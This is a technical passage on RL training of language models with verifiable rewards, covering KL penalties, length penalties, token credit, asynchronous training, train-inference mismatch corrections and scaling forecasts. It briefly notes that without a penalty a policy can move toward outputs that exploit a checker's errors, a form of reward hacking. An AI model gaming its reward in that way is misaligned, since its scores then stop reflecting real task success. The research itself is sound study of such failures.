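The penalty's strength, $\beta$, determines how far training can shift the model's probabilities. In the ideal case, where the penalty applies to whole responses and the reward is 1 or 0, training can raise a correct response's odds against a wrong one by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ this factor is about 22,000, so a solution that starts with a probability of one in $10^{20}$ would stay negligible however long training ran. With $\beta=0.01$ it is about $10^{43}$, so the penalty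 rules out almost nothing in principle, though it can still slow training.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the penalty's original purpose no longer applies. In RLHF, it kept the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model had learned to judge, and they say a rule-based checker has no such limits. But checkers do make systematic errors, and without the penalty the policy can move more freely towards outputs that exploit them. The penalty also restrains loss of entropy and drift in abilities that the training tasks don't test. NVIDIA's ProRL kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference model.

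Two recent methods keep a penalty but change what it penalises. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, penalise distance from the policy that generated the current data, which limits each round of updates without tying the model to its starting point. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, found that the probabilities a model assigns to the training questions drift steadily during GRPO, even when an ordinary KL penalty keeps its answers close to the reference. They penalise that drift and don't constrain the answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 33.6 per cent, compared with 27.4 for GRPO with the usual penalty. These figures are averaged over sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, so they partly reflect how well each model performs under very random sampling. The method also gives some questions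 more weight than others, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

### When responses grow out of control

Yu and colleagues' failed Clip-Cov run shows how quickly overlong responses can make a model collapse. The model's MATH-500 score fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. Over the same period, responses filled the length limit, and the share that put an answer in the required box fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Almost every rollout then failed, so rewards within each group were equal, which left no training signal to help the model recover.

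Every run needs a length limit, and the developer has to decide how to reward a response that hits it. Giving it the same reward as a wrong answer penalises sound reasoning for being unfinished. The DAPO team first excluded these responses from the loss, which raised their AIME score from 30 to 36 per cent, more than any other single change except dynamic sampling. But a model that never loses anything by running on has no reason to stop. They therefore added a gradual penalty for a response of length $|y|$ near the maximum $L$:

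$$\frac{(L-c)-|y|}{c}\qquad\text{for } L-c<|y|\le L,$$

with $L=20{,}480$ and $c=4{,}096$. Nothing happens up to 16,384 tokens. A response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5, and one at the limit loses 1, which cancels the reward for a correct answer. This brought another 3 points.

MiniMax also stops responses early when they get stuck in a loop. A looping model assigns each next token a probability close to 1, so generation ends once 3,000 tokens in a row have each had a probability above 0.99. This catches loops that a search for repeated text would miss, and it keeps their large gradients out of the update.

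Raising the length limit can also destabilize the model's output. MiniMax raised M1's limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in five steps, moving on only when the model's text was stable and its longest responses were nearing the current limit. Late in each stage, the ends of responses still tended to become garbled. The team traced this to wrong answers getting longer faster than right ones. If the last stretch of the window contains mostly wrong answers, most updates there lower the probability of what the model wrote, and few raise the probability of a correct alternative.

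### One reward for thousands of tokens

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, and GRPO spreads it evenly over possibly thousands of tokens. Identifying the decisive steps therefore takes many rollouts, which increases the compute needed for a long run.

The most direct way to give finer credit is to measure the effect of each step. VinePPO (2024) restarts the model from points inside a response and counts how often it succeeds. If 2 of 8 continuations succeed before a step and 6 of 8 after it, the step is credited with +0.5. But a response with 20 steps needs about 160 extra continuations. A process reward model, which predicts whether each step is sound, takes less compute to run, but it must be trained on labelled steps and reintroduces a learned reward that the policy can exploit.

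Cheaper methods use the policy's own uncertainty. A team led by Shenzhi Wang found in 2025 that training only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy preserved or improved accuracy, which suggests that most of the other updates contribute little. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (a PayPal team, unconnected with Dr. GRPO), look instead at the gap between the model's two most likely tokens. A gap of 0.9 or more gives a score $h$ of 0, a gap of 0.3 or less gives 1, and the score changes linearly in between. In a response with a positive advantage $A$, the advantage of token $t$ becomes

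$$A_t=A\,\frac{4^{h_t}}{\text{average of }4^{h}\text{ over the response}}.$$

Tokens with gaps of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20 receive 0.43$A$, 0.86$A$ and 1.71$A$, respectively. If the response has a negative advantage, the order reverses, so the update penalizes close decisions less than confident ones.

The PayPal team compared this with GRPO in runs of 200 steps. MiniCPM5-2B-Base improved with all five samples of training problems, and its average score over six benchmarks rose from 29.4 to 36.0 per cent. Its pass@32 rose from 58.1 to 71.9 per cent. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 4.8 points over three samples.

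These gains are large for a change that needs no extra model or rollouts, but better credit may not have caused them. The new models' answers were two to three times as long, and across all the runs, those with longer answers scored higher. The two largest gains came where GRPO's answers had shrunk to fewer than 850 tokens, so the method may have worked partly by preventing that. The team also didn't test giving the extra credit to random tokens, so they can't say whether it matters which tokens receive it. Yu and colleagues compared several losses, including EP-GRPO, a 2026 method that also varies credit with the model's uncertainty. At 7 billion parameters, EP-GRPO had the highest pass@64 on MATH-500, at 94.8 per cent, but DAPO, which gives every token the same credit, was more accurate with a single answer.

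## Why do stale samples and small numerical differences derail training?

Large runs never train on perfectly on-policy rollouts, because the rollouts come from older weights and the software that generates them calculates different probabilities from the training software. The difference is usually tiny for any one token, but it can push many updates in the same direction. Each update also changes the model that writes the next rollouts, so the errors can build up instead of averaging out.

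### Why generation and training run apart

Generating text and training on it make different demands on hardware. A model generates one token at a time and reads its weights from memory for each one, so generation software runs many responses together and uses each read for all of them. Training software processes all the tokens of a finished response at once, but it also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Developers therefore use separate specialised programs, such as vLLM for generation and Megatron for training, and large runs usually give each program its own processors.

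Generating rollouts takes most of the training time. A single batch of 32,000-token rollouts from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours, and the training processors are idle until it finishes, according to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a comparison of 16 open-source training libraries.

The slowest rollout makes this worse. If 512 rollouts run side by side, and 511 finish in 10 minutes while one takes an hour, they use 5,170 of the 30,720 minutes available, so the generating hardware is busy 17 per cent of the time. Agents produce the most extreme cases, because some coding episodes end within minutes and others run for hours or days.

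Idle processors matter more now that reinforcement learning uses so much computing time. According to Lambert's December lecture, R1's reinforcement learning used about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as its pre-training. Beam's used about 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than 1.7 times as many as its pre-training. Leaving Beam's processors idle half the time would have wasted 3.5 million GPU-hours. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes a system for training models of 3 trillion parameters on clusters of 10,000 processors.

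### Synchronous, asynchronous and in-flight designs

In a synchronous design, the sampler and the trainer take turns. The sampler loads the current weights and generates a whole batch of rollouts. The verifier scores the batch, the trainer updates the weights, and the sampler loads the new weights before starting again. This keeps the rollouts as fresh as possible, but the sampler and trainer each spend much of their time waiting for the other.

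An asynchronous design runs both at once:

1. The sampler generates continuously. It puts each finished rollout into a buffer, along with the probability it gave each token.
2. The trainer takes a batch from the buffer as soon as there are enough rollouts, and updates the weights.
3. The trainer sends new weights to the sampler at intervals, while rollouts from the old weights are still in the buffer or unfinished.

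Some rollouts are still unfinished when new weights arrive. Machine Learning at Scale's *Your RL Training Loop Is a Distributed Systems Problem* gives the example of a rollout that takes 30 minutes when new weights arrive every 60 seconds. Aborting it wastes the work already done, but letting it finish on the old weights makes it about 30 versions out of date. The remaining option is an in-flight update, in which the sampler pauses, loads the new weights and continues the same response from where it stopped. verl's asynchronous trainer works this way, and also lets the developer limit how many samples from old weights it may use.

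An in-flight update, which changes the sampler's weights partway through a response, keeps the newest tokens fresh, but a single response may then contain tokens from 30 different policies. If the sampler also keeps its old key-value cache, the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens, it computes the next token from new weights and old results, a combination that matches no version of the model.

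The gain in speed has made asynchronous training standard. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, a survey from June 2026, lists GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and several other open-weight models whose developers report two to three times the throughput of synchronous training. Limiting the age of the rollouts makes training more stable but reduces the speedup, especially on long tasks. If the trainer discards rollouts that are too old, it loses the slowest ones first, which are likely to come from the hardest problems.

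### Weight lag and training-inference mismatch

Weight lag is the number of updates made to the model's weights between generating a rollout and training on it. If the trainer updates the weights every two minutes, a 7-minute mathematics rollout is three or four updates behind when it finishes, and a 93-minute software rollout is about 46 behind.

Training-inference mismatch is the difference between the probabilities that the two programs calculate from the same weights. It exists even in a synchronous run. The importance-sampling ratio for a token separates the two gaps:

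$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}}_{\text{weight lag}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ denotes the weights that generated the token, and "train" and "sample" show which program calculated the probability. Standard GRPO uses the training software to calculate both probabilities in its ratio, so the ratio accounts only for the weight lag and leaves the mismatch between the two programs uncorrected.

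Including the mismatch in the ratio is not enough, because clipping treats it the same way as real changes in the policy. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a run by the company Fireworks with the model GLM-5.2. The KL divergence between the two programs was only about 0.013, yet clipping discarded roughly 45 per cent of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. In a run where both programs gave identical results, no tokens were clipped and training stayed stable.

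### How the same weights give different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. The next number after 2 that BF16 can represent is 2.015625. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 lands exactly halfway between them, and the computer rounds back down to 2. Adding 0.0078125 again still gives 2. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, they make 0.015625, and adding that to 2 gives 2.015625.

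A model computes an enormous number of such sums. The low-level routines that perform them, called kernels, split the work into blocks according to the shape of the input. The sampler processes a few new tokens for many responses at a time, and the trainer processes whole responses, so their kernels add the same terms in different orders. Even within the sampler, a token's probability can depend on how many other responses share the batch. Splitting the model across a different number of processors also changes the order.

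Developers also create mismatch deliberately when they quantize the model for generation, storing its numbers in 8 or even 4 bits so that it runs faster and uses less memory. The trainer usually keeps 16 bits because gradients need the precision. The two programs are also written separately, so they can have different bugs.

Mixture-of-experts models are the most sensitive, because a small rounding error can change which sub-networks process a token. Suppose the router, which selects the sub-networks, scores two candidates for the last available place at 0.2501 and 0.2499. An error of 0.0003 can swap them. If this happened in one of every thousand routing decisions, a model with 48 such layers would route about 5 per cent of tokens differently in at least one layer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the mismatch in these models has a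 heavy tail, meaning that it is large for a small number of tokens. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the differences were concentrated near zero.

### Why exact reweighting fails

In theory, importance sampling corrects both gaps at once. The trainer multiplies each response's update by

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\rho_t,$$

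where $\rho_t$ is the ratio for token $t$. The average update is then exactly what fresh rollouts would have produced. The trouble is the product. If every token in a response has a ratio of 1.001, a response of 10,000 tokens has a weight of $1.001^{10000}\approx22{,}000$. With 0.999 instead, the weight is about 0.00005.

In practice, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so independent errors partly cancel, but not nearly enough. If the logarithms of the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.02, the logarithm of the product of 10,000 ratios has a standard deviation of $0.02\times\sqrt{10000}=2$. Assuming a normal distribution, 1,000 responses with such weights carry about as much information as 18 unweighted ones. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a few stale rollouts with huge weights dominated the updates in tests on mathematics, reasoning and tool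 use. Their method, VCPO, controls the variance of the updates. On a long tool-use task, it matched the performance of synchronous training and was 2.5 times faster.

Most trainers avoid the product and weight each token by its own ratio. This corrects the choice of that token but not the distribution of the text before or after it. Single ratios can still be very large, so developers limit them. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio, often at 2. Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed it for the mismatch in 2025, after experiments with a dense 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Libraries including verl and OpenRLHF soon added it. Masked importance sampling gives zero weight to tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range.

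Both methods bias the update. Suppose a position has two possible tokens, and the trainer gives the rare one a probability of 3 per cent while the sampler gives it 1 per cent. Every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn and the average update should be zero. The update raises the rare token's logit by 0.97 units each time that token appears and lowers it by 0.03 each time the common token appears. The table shows the average over the sampler's choices.

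| Correction | Weight on the rare token | Average push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.020 |
| Full ratio | 3 | 0 |
| Truncated at 2 | 2 | −0.010 |
| Masked above 2 | 0 | −0.029 |

Without a correction, the rare token loses probability only because the sampler doesn't produce it often enough. Truncation removes half of this bias. Masking increases the bias because it discards the few samples that would raise the rare token's probability and keeps those that lower it.

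Stale rollouts also interfere with clipping. If clipping measures distance from the policy that generated the rollouts, the current policy may already have reached the clipping limit on an old rollout before the round begins. Bai and colleagues describe how the system AReaL uses importance weights to account for the older policy but clips around a more recent one.

### Drift and score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, published in September, argue that the push in this example is the main reason mismatch ruins training. Statisticians call $s_v=\nabla_\theta\log p_v$ the score of token $v$. It is the direction that makes the token more likely. If the trainer's own probabilities $p_v$ also determine how often each token appears, the average score is zero:

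$$\sum_v p_v\nabla_\theta\log p_v=\sum_v\nabla_\theta p_v=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

But the tokens appear with the sampler's probabilities $q_v$, so the average score is

$$\bar s=\sum_v q_v\,s_v,$$

which is generally zero only when the two policies match. The average update for the token then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}},$$

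where $R$ is the reward or advantage. Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to success. The drift moves the trainer towards the sampler's probabilities when the average reward is positive and away from them when it is negative.

Imitating the sampler is harmful because the sampler changes with the trainer. If the sampler stayed fixed, the trainer in the two-token example would lower the rare token's probability from 3 to 1 per cent and stop. But the sampler is a distorted copy of the trainer. Suppose the distortion always cuts the rare token's probability to a third of the trainer's value. Once the trainer reaches 1 per cent and passes on its weights, the sampler gives the token 0.33 per cent, and the trainer keeps lowering its own value towards zero. This explains why a model can learn safely from another model's fixed answers, even if they differ greatly from its own, yet collapse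 when it trains on answers from a slightly inaccurate copy of itself.

Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, reduces drift but doesn't remove it. The advantages in a group add up to zero over whole responses, but not at each point within them. After a promising first half, the expected advantage is positive, so the trainer moves towards the sampler on the tokens that follow. After a mistake, the expected advantage is negative and the trainer moves away. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on number puzzles, using a slightly altered copy of the model as the sampler. As expected from this explanation, training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable with group-centred rewards.

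Their remedy, score centering, subtracts the average score from each token's score:

$$\tilde s_v=s_v-\bar s.$$

In the example, $\bar s$ is −0.02 for the rare token's logit. Subtracting it changes the push to $0.97+0.02=0.99$ when the rare token appears and to $-0.03+0.02=-0.01$ when the common token appears. The average push is then $0.01\times0.99-0.99\times0.01=0$, and the signal is unchanged. The calculation uses no ratio, so a rare token can't produce an enormous weight. But the signal still reflects what the sampler tends to write rather than what the trainer would.

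An exact calculation requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Storing these for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin instead store only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position, which takes about 17 gigabytes, and fill in the rest from the trainer's distribution. This approximation worked as well as the full calculation in every setting they tried and added less than 1 per cent to the running time.

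### How well score centering works

Marek and Ryabinin first trained Qwen3-0.6B on the number puzzles with fixed random noise added to the sampler's weights. Truncated importance sampling was stable at the lowest noise level, but collapsed at about step 180 at the next level and step 40 at the highest. Only score centering, alone or combined with truncation or masking, remained stable at all three levels.

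They then trained a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on mathematics for 800 steps, lowering the precision of the sampler and its key-value cache. The table gives the final training accuracy.

| Precision of the sampler | No correction | Truncated weights | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | About the same | About the same |
| The same, with a 4-bit cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
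| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer cache | Under 5% | 12% | 30% |

Masked weights also collapsed late in the second setting, as one would expect if masking adds to the drift. Score centering clearly beat truncation only in the harshest setting, and even there it reached about half the accuracy possible in the mildest setting. Some of that gap may come from the sampler, since a heavily quantized model makes more mistakes.

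The result was different under weight lag. When the small model's sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with truncated or masked importance weights. Drift is then only part of the problem, because the trainer and the sampler have come to assign high probability to different continuations. PPO and DAPO did not collapse in this test, but they did under quantization and random noise. Their clipping is designed for a policy that changes gradually, as it does under weight lag.

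These tests used short responses. Marek and Ryabinin also made the mismatch far more severe than a developer would normally accept, because they could not afford runs long enough for mild mismatch to do damage. They assume that mild mismatch has the same effect more slowly, but this has yet to be tested in a long run. If they are right, it would reconcile two reports they cite. One team found 8-bit generation stable with token weights alone, while Microsoft AI saw runs diverge with 16-bit generation despite trying to keep the mismatch small. Some developers have already adopted score centering, and Lambert names the Ripple-65B model and the training service Tinker.

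### Adding a penalty for moving away

Score centering can still fail when the trainer's policy has moved far from the sampler's. Suppose the sampler starts a game by picking up a key but usually doesn't use it. Picking up the key then looks worthless in its rollouts. If the trainer has since learned to open doors, the same move would now be valuable, but correcting that one token's probability can't reveal this. The problem is worse for agents than for models that answer a single question, because an agent's actions also change its later observations.

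Regularized Score Centering, which Bai and colleagues introduced in November 2026, keeps the trainer close enough to the sampler for old rollouts to remain informative. It subtracts

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot\mid h)\big)$$

from the objective at each point $h$ in a rollout, where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote it.

Bai and colleagues compared the methods on six agent tasks, including online shopping, games and software engineering. With the penalty and truncated weights, their method had the best final score on all six. On AppWorld, a test of using apps, it scored 14.3 per cent higher than score centering with or without truncation. On BabyAI, a set of simple games, it scored 9.9 times as high as the next-best method, though a ratio that large may mean the other method scored close to zero. Longer gaps between refreshes also weakened ordinary score centering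 on number puzzles and on mathematics with mixture-of-experts models. The evidence that the penalty helps is therefore strongest for agent tasks and stale rollouts, and weaker for numerical mismatch alone.

### Why the mismatch grows in mixture-of-experts models

A difference in rounding should stay about the same size throughout a run. In mixture-of-experts models it often grows, even when the trainer copies its weights to the sampler at every step. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, published in February, explain this as a side effect of optimisation. Let $X$ be a token's contribution to the objective and $\rho$ the trainer's probability for it divided by the sampler's. Averaging over the sampler's tokens instead of the trainer's gives

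$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sample}}[X]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\frac{X}{\rho}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[X]+\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{train}}\!\left(X,\frac1\rho\right),$$

because $1/\rho$ averages 1 under the trainer's probabilities. The covariance is an unintended bonus. Training can increase it by making the sampler overproduce the tokens that contribute most to the objective, which means making the two programs disagree more. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking, by analogy with reward hacking, although here the verifier may be perfect.

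They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with 128 problems per step, 16 responses per problem and four updates per batch. Truncated importance sampling, which reduces the bias without changing the software, made the mismatch grow much more slowly but didn't stop it. It also slowed the fall in entropy and raised the AIME 2024 score.

When Dong and colleagues tightened GRPO's upper clipping limit from 28 to 20 per cent, the mismatch grew faster, which is the opposite of what developers intend. By step 400, GRPO was clipping 0.13 per cent of tokens under the loosest limit and 0.35 per cent under the tightest. GSPO, which clips whole responses, had a clipping rate of 8.5 per cent without the same growth in mismatch. The amount of clipping therefore can't explain the faster growth. The likelier cause is that clipping individual tokens removes some parts of a response and keeps others, which distorts the balance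 between them. However, GSPO also uses a different ratio from GRPO, and the evidence comes from one model on processors with relatively low numerical precision.

In both this account and Marek and Ryabinin's, a small systematic bias in the update changes the weights, which in turn makes the bias larger. The accounts differ about where the bias acts. Marek and Ryabinin's drift exists even when every reward is the same, while Dong and colleagues' covariance depends on how a token's contribution to the objective relates to the numerical error.

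### Making the two programs agree

Developers can also remove the mismatch instead of correcting for it. The simplest step is to use a more precise number format. FP16, another 16-bit format, rounds eight times more finely than BF16 but covers a much narrower range of values. Marek and Ryabinin note that switching both programs to FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch without eliminating it. The ScaleRL project used 32-bit precision only for the model's last layer, where precision matters most.

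For mixture-of-experts models, developers can use routing replay. As Zixuan Wang (2026) describes it, the sampler records which sub-networks processed each token, and the trainer sends the token through the same ones. This prevents rounding errors from changing the route, the source of the largest disagreements between sampler and trainer, but small differences within each sub-network remain. verl's *Adding DeepSeek V4 support* (2026) treats routing replay as an optional feature of the training software.

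To remove the mismatch completely, the sampler and the trainer must perform every sum in the same order. Batch-invariant kernels always divide a token's calculation the same way, whatever else is in the batch. Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out that this is not enough if the sampler splits the model across four processors and the trainer across eight. Their kernels add the partial results in a fixed tree pattern, so the total doesn't depend on the number of processors. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) presents Unimatch, another system for the same problem.

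Zhang and colleagues at Google made the sampler and the trainer agree on 64 TPU processors in four steps. They fixed the order of sums within each chip, then the order in which chips combine their results. They used the same code in both programs to turn the model's final output into probabilities. Finally, the trainer reused the sampler's calculation and added only what it needed for gradients. To find remaining errors, they had the sampler score each finished response again in one pass. If the new probabilities differ from the original ones, the fault is within the sampler, and if they differ from the trainer's, the fault is between the two programs.

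Making training and inference probabilities agree exactly used to slow runs a lot. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, an early demonstration with the small model Qwen3 1.7B, the matched run took 2.4 times as long as the unmatched one. By October 2026, the vLLM team had matched every token's probability in DeepSeek-V4-Flash while losing 8.7 per cent of generation throughput, so the same rollouts took about 10 per cent longer.

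### REINFORCE Zero

Exact agreement can't remove weight lag, which an asynchronous run has by design. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) present REINFORCE Zero, a method from NVIDIA and Inferact, in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*. The method removes the mismatch, then corrects the lag with ordinary importance weights for each token, without a cap or mask. They find that weight lag changes the ratios smoothly, because each update moves the policy only a little, and that importance sampling controls it, while the effect of mismatched kernels fluctuates and persists even with importance sampling.

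This fits the theory of drift. Full token ratios leave no drift, as in the two-token example. Developers cap them only because some are too large to use, and the cap introduces bias. If most of the extreme ratios come from mismatched kernels, matching the kernels removes the need for the cap and so avoids the bias.

REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates, 25 times as many as Marek and Ryabinin's largest runs, so slow drift had more time to appear. It ran with lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics and still learned at a lag of 64 on agent tasks. Its training steps were 2.40 times as fast as in synchronous training with the same matched kernels.

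That speed-up comes from running generation and training at the same time, not from matched kernels, which are somewhat slower than unmatched ones. Other asynchronous systems report similar speed-ups. *Stable Asynchrony* also found extreme weights in stale rollouts, which seems to conflict with the claim that lag is easy to correct. The type of weight may explain the conflict, since the product of token ratios over a whole response can be extreme even when each ratio is moderate. Token weights also don't solve the problem of the forgotten key, because they don't correct for what the sampler did after each token.

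Matching kernels takes engineering work for each new model and type of processor, although Shen and colleagues now have an AI agent do the alignment. Their software supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where the time per generation step stays within 10 per cent of normal, and Kimi K3.1, including on AMD's processors. The slowdown is now small for these models, although Marek and Ryabinin had called removing the mismatch completely impractical because it would slow generation.

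Matching the generation and training programs has a larger drawback when a developer wants to generate in 4 bits and train in 16. Their outputs can't match at different precisions, so to make them match the developer must either train at the lower precision too or give up the faster generation. Score centering is designed for that case. A 10 per cent slowdown is a small sacrifice for stability if the alternative is 16-bit generation with unmatched kernels, but a fair comparison with heavily quantized generation would also have to count the speed lost by matching.

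## Can a short run predict what a long run will achieve?

A stable run can still waste money if its gains level off soon after a developer commits to it. Developers therefore want to forecast a run's result from its early part or from a cheaper trial. Such forecasts have worked on problems like those in the training set, over roughly a doubling of compute. There is much less evidence for longer forecasts or other kinds of task.

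### What a run costs

Lambert compares the two main stages of training in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour.

| Model | Released | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam | October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 |

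The last ratio is the least certain, because Lambert had to estimate how many processors Thinking Machines used to pre-train Inkling 2 Small. Lambert also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024 and late 2026, pre-training fell from 67 to 7 per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5 to 55 per cent.

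GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation. They measure how long the processors ran, and a processor generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory instead of doing arithmetic. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pre-training used 21 per cent of the processors' peak arithmetic capacity. Beam's reinforcement learning took 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as its pre-training, so it did more arithmetic only if it used, on average, more than about 12 per cent of peak capacity.

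Beam's run used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts, or about one for every four minutes of processor time. About 110,000 rollouts were in progress at once, which implies that the average rollout took about 44 minutes. New weights reached the samplers in 12 seconds.

Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection used about 1.3 billion sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which the model works, across its main run, evaluations and experiments. If each rollout in the main run used one sandbox, that run accounts for only about 8 per cent of the total. Better forecasts could make some of the experiments unnecessary.

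### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a curve that could predict a long run's performance from a short one, and for a training recipe that would follow it, which they named ScaleRL. Most of their runs used an 8-billion-parameter model that they had first fine-tuned on worked reasoning. They trained it on Polaris, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, usually with 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Every 100 steps, they tested the model by having it attempt each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times.

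They describe the average pass rate on the held-out problems, $R$, after $C$ GPU-hours as

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

- $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the asymptote, the pass rate that the recipe approaches as compute grows without limit.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that midpoint.

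The fraction of the gain made so far is $\sigma\big(B\log(C/C_{\text{mid}})\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The pass rate therefore follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

Suppose a model starts at 0.30, its asymptote is 0.61 and its midpoint is 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, $B=1$ | Pass rate, $B=2$ |
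|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 8,000 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 32,000 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

When compute $C$ is well past the midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$, the remaining gap to the ceiling $A$ is about $(A-R_0)(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$. With $B=1$, each doubling of compute halves this gap. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 GPU-hours would add less than one point.

Researchers who forecast pre-training usually fit a power law, which here would be $R=A-D/C^B$ with a constant $D$. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to their longest run. Using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, they got an asymptote of 1.0, a perfect score. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours, the asymptote fell to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. (They considered only asymptotes from 0.45 to 0.80 for the sigmoid, so that fit could not have returned 1.0, but 0.645 is well inside those limits.) The two formulas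 agree only when compute is far above the sigmoid's midpoint, which was about 11,000 GPU-hours for this run, so much of the data came from a range where the power law doesn't hold.

### Forecasting the second half of a run

In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The later measurements followed the forecast closely. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitting to 16,000 GPU-hours and continuing to 45,000, and the later measurements again matched the curve.

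These tests were easier than the amounts of compute suggest. According to the fitted values, the first model had already made 93 per cent of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98 per cent by 100,000. The remaining rise was at most 3 points, or about 1.6 if the model started at 0.30. Three repeats of a smaller ScaleRL run gave asymptotes that varied by up to 0.015, and the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise. A forecast of no further improvement would therefore also have been nearly right. For Scout, the forecast covered the rise from 90 to 98 per cent of the gain.

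The forecast also required the first half of the long run, so a developer could use it to decide whether to finish the run, but not whether to start it. The method saves more compute when a developer uses it to choose between recipes, because the trials can be shorter. Most of the team's final comparisons stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the longest run.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, which is small by current standards. DeepSeek used roughly as many for R1-Zero, on slower processors, and Beam's run was about 70 times as long.

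### Which choices raise the asymptote

Khatri and colleagues first tested changes to a baseline that resembled GRPO without a KL penalty, mostly in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Changes to the loss and to numerical precision had the largest effects. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO raised the asymptote substantially. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch between sampler and trainer, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Excluding groups whose responses all received the same reward from the loss and permanently dropping problems the model had mastered also raised the asymptote. Averaging the loss by prompt gave a higher asymptote than averaging it by sample or token.

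Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached its asymptote. The three ways of normalising advantages performed about the same. In-flight weight updates were much more efficient than alternating between generation and training. The team describes the two designs' asymptotes as similar in the main text, but in an appendix counts this choice among the few that shift the asymptote.

The team then combined the best options into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time almost none of the changes affected the asymptote, and every version finished within 0.02 of the others, including the one with DAPO's loss and the one without the 32-bit layer. The versions still differed in efficiency. For example, when the team fitted all the runs with a common asymptote, ScaleRL had an exponent of 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss.

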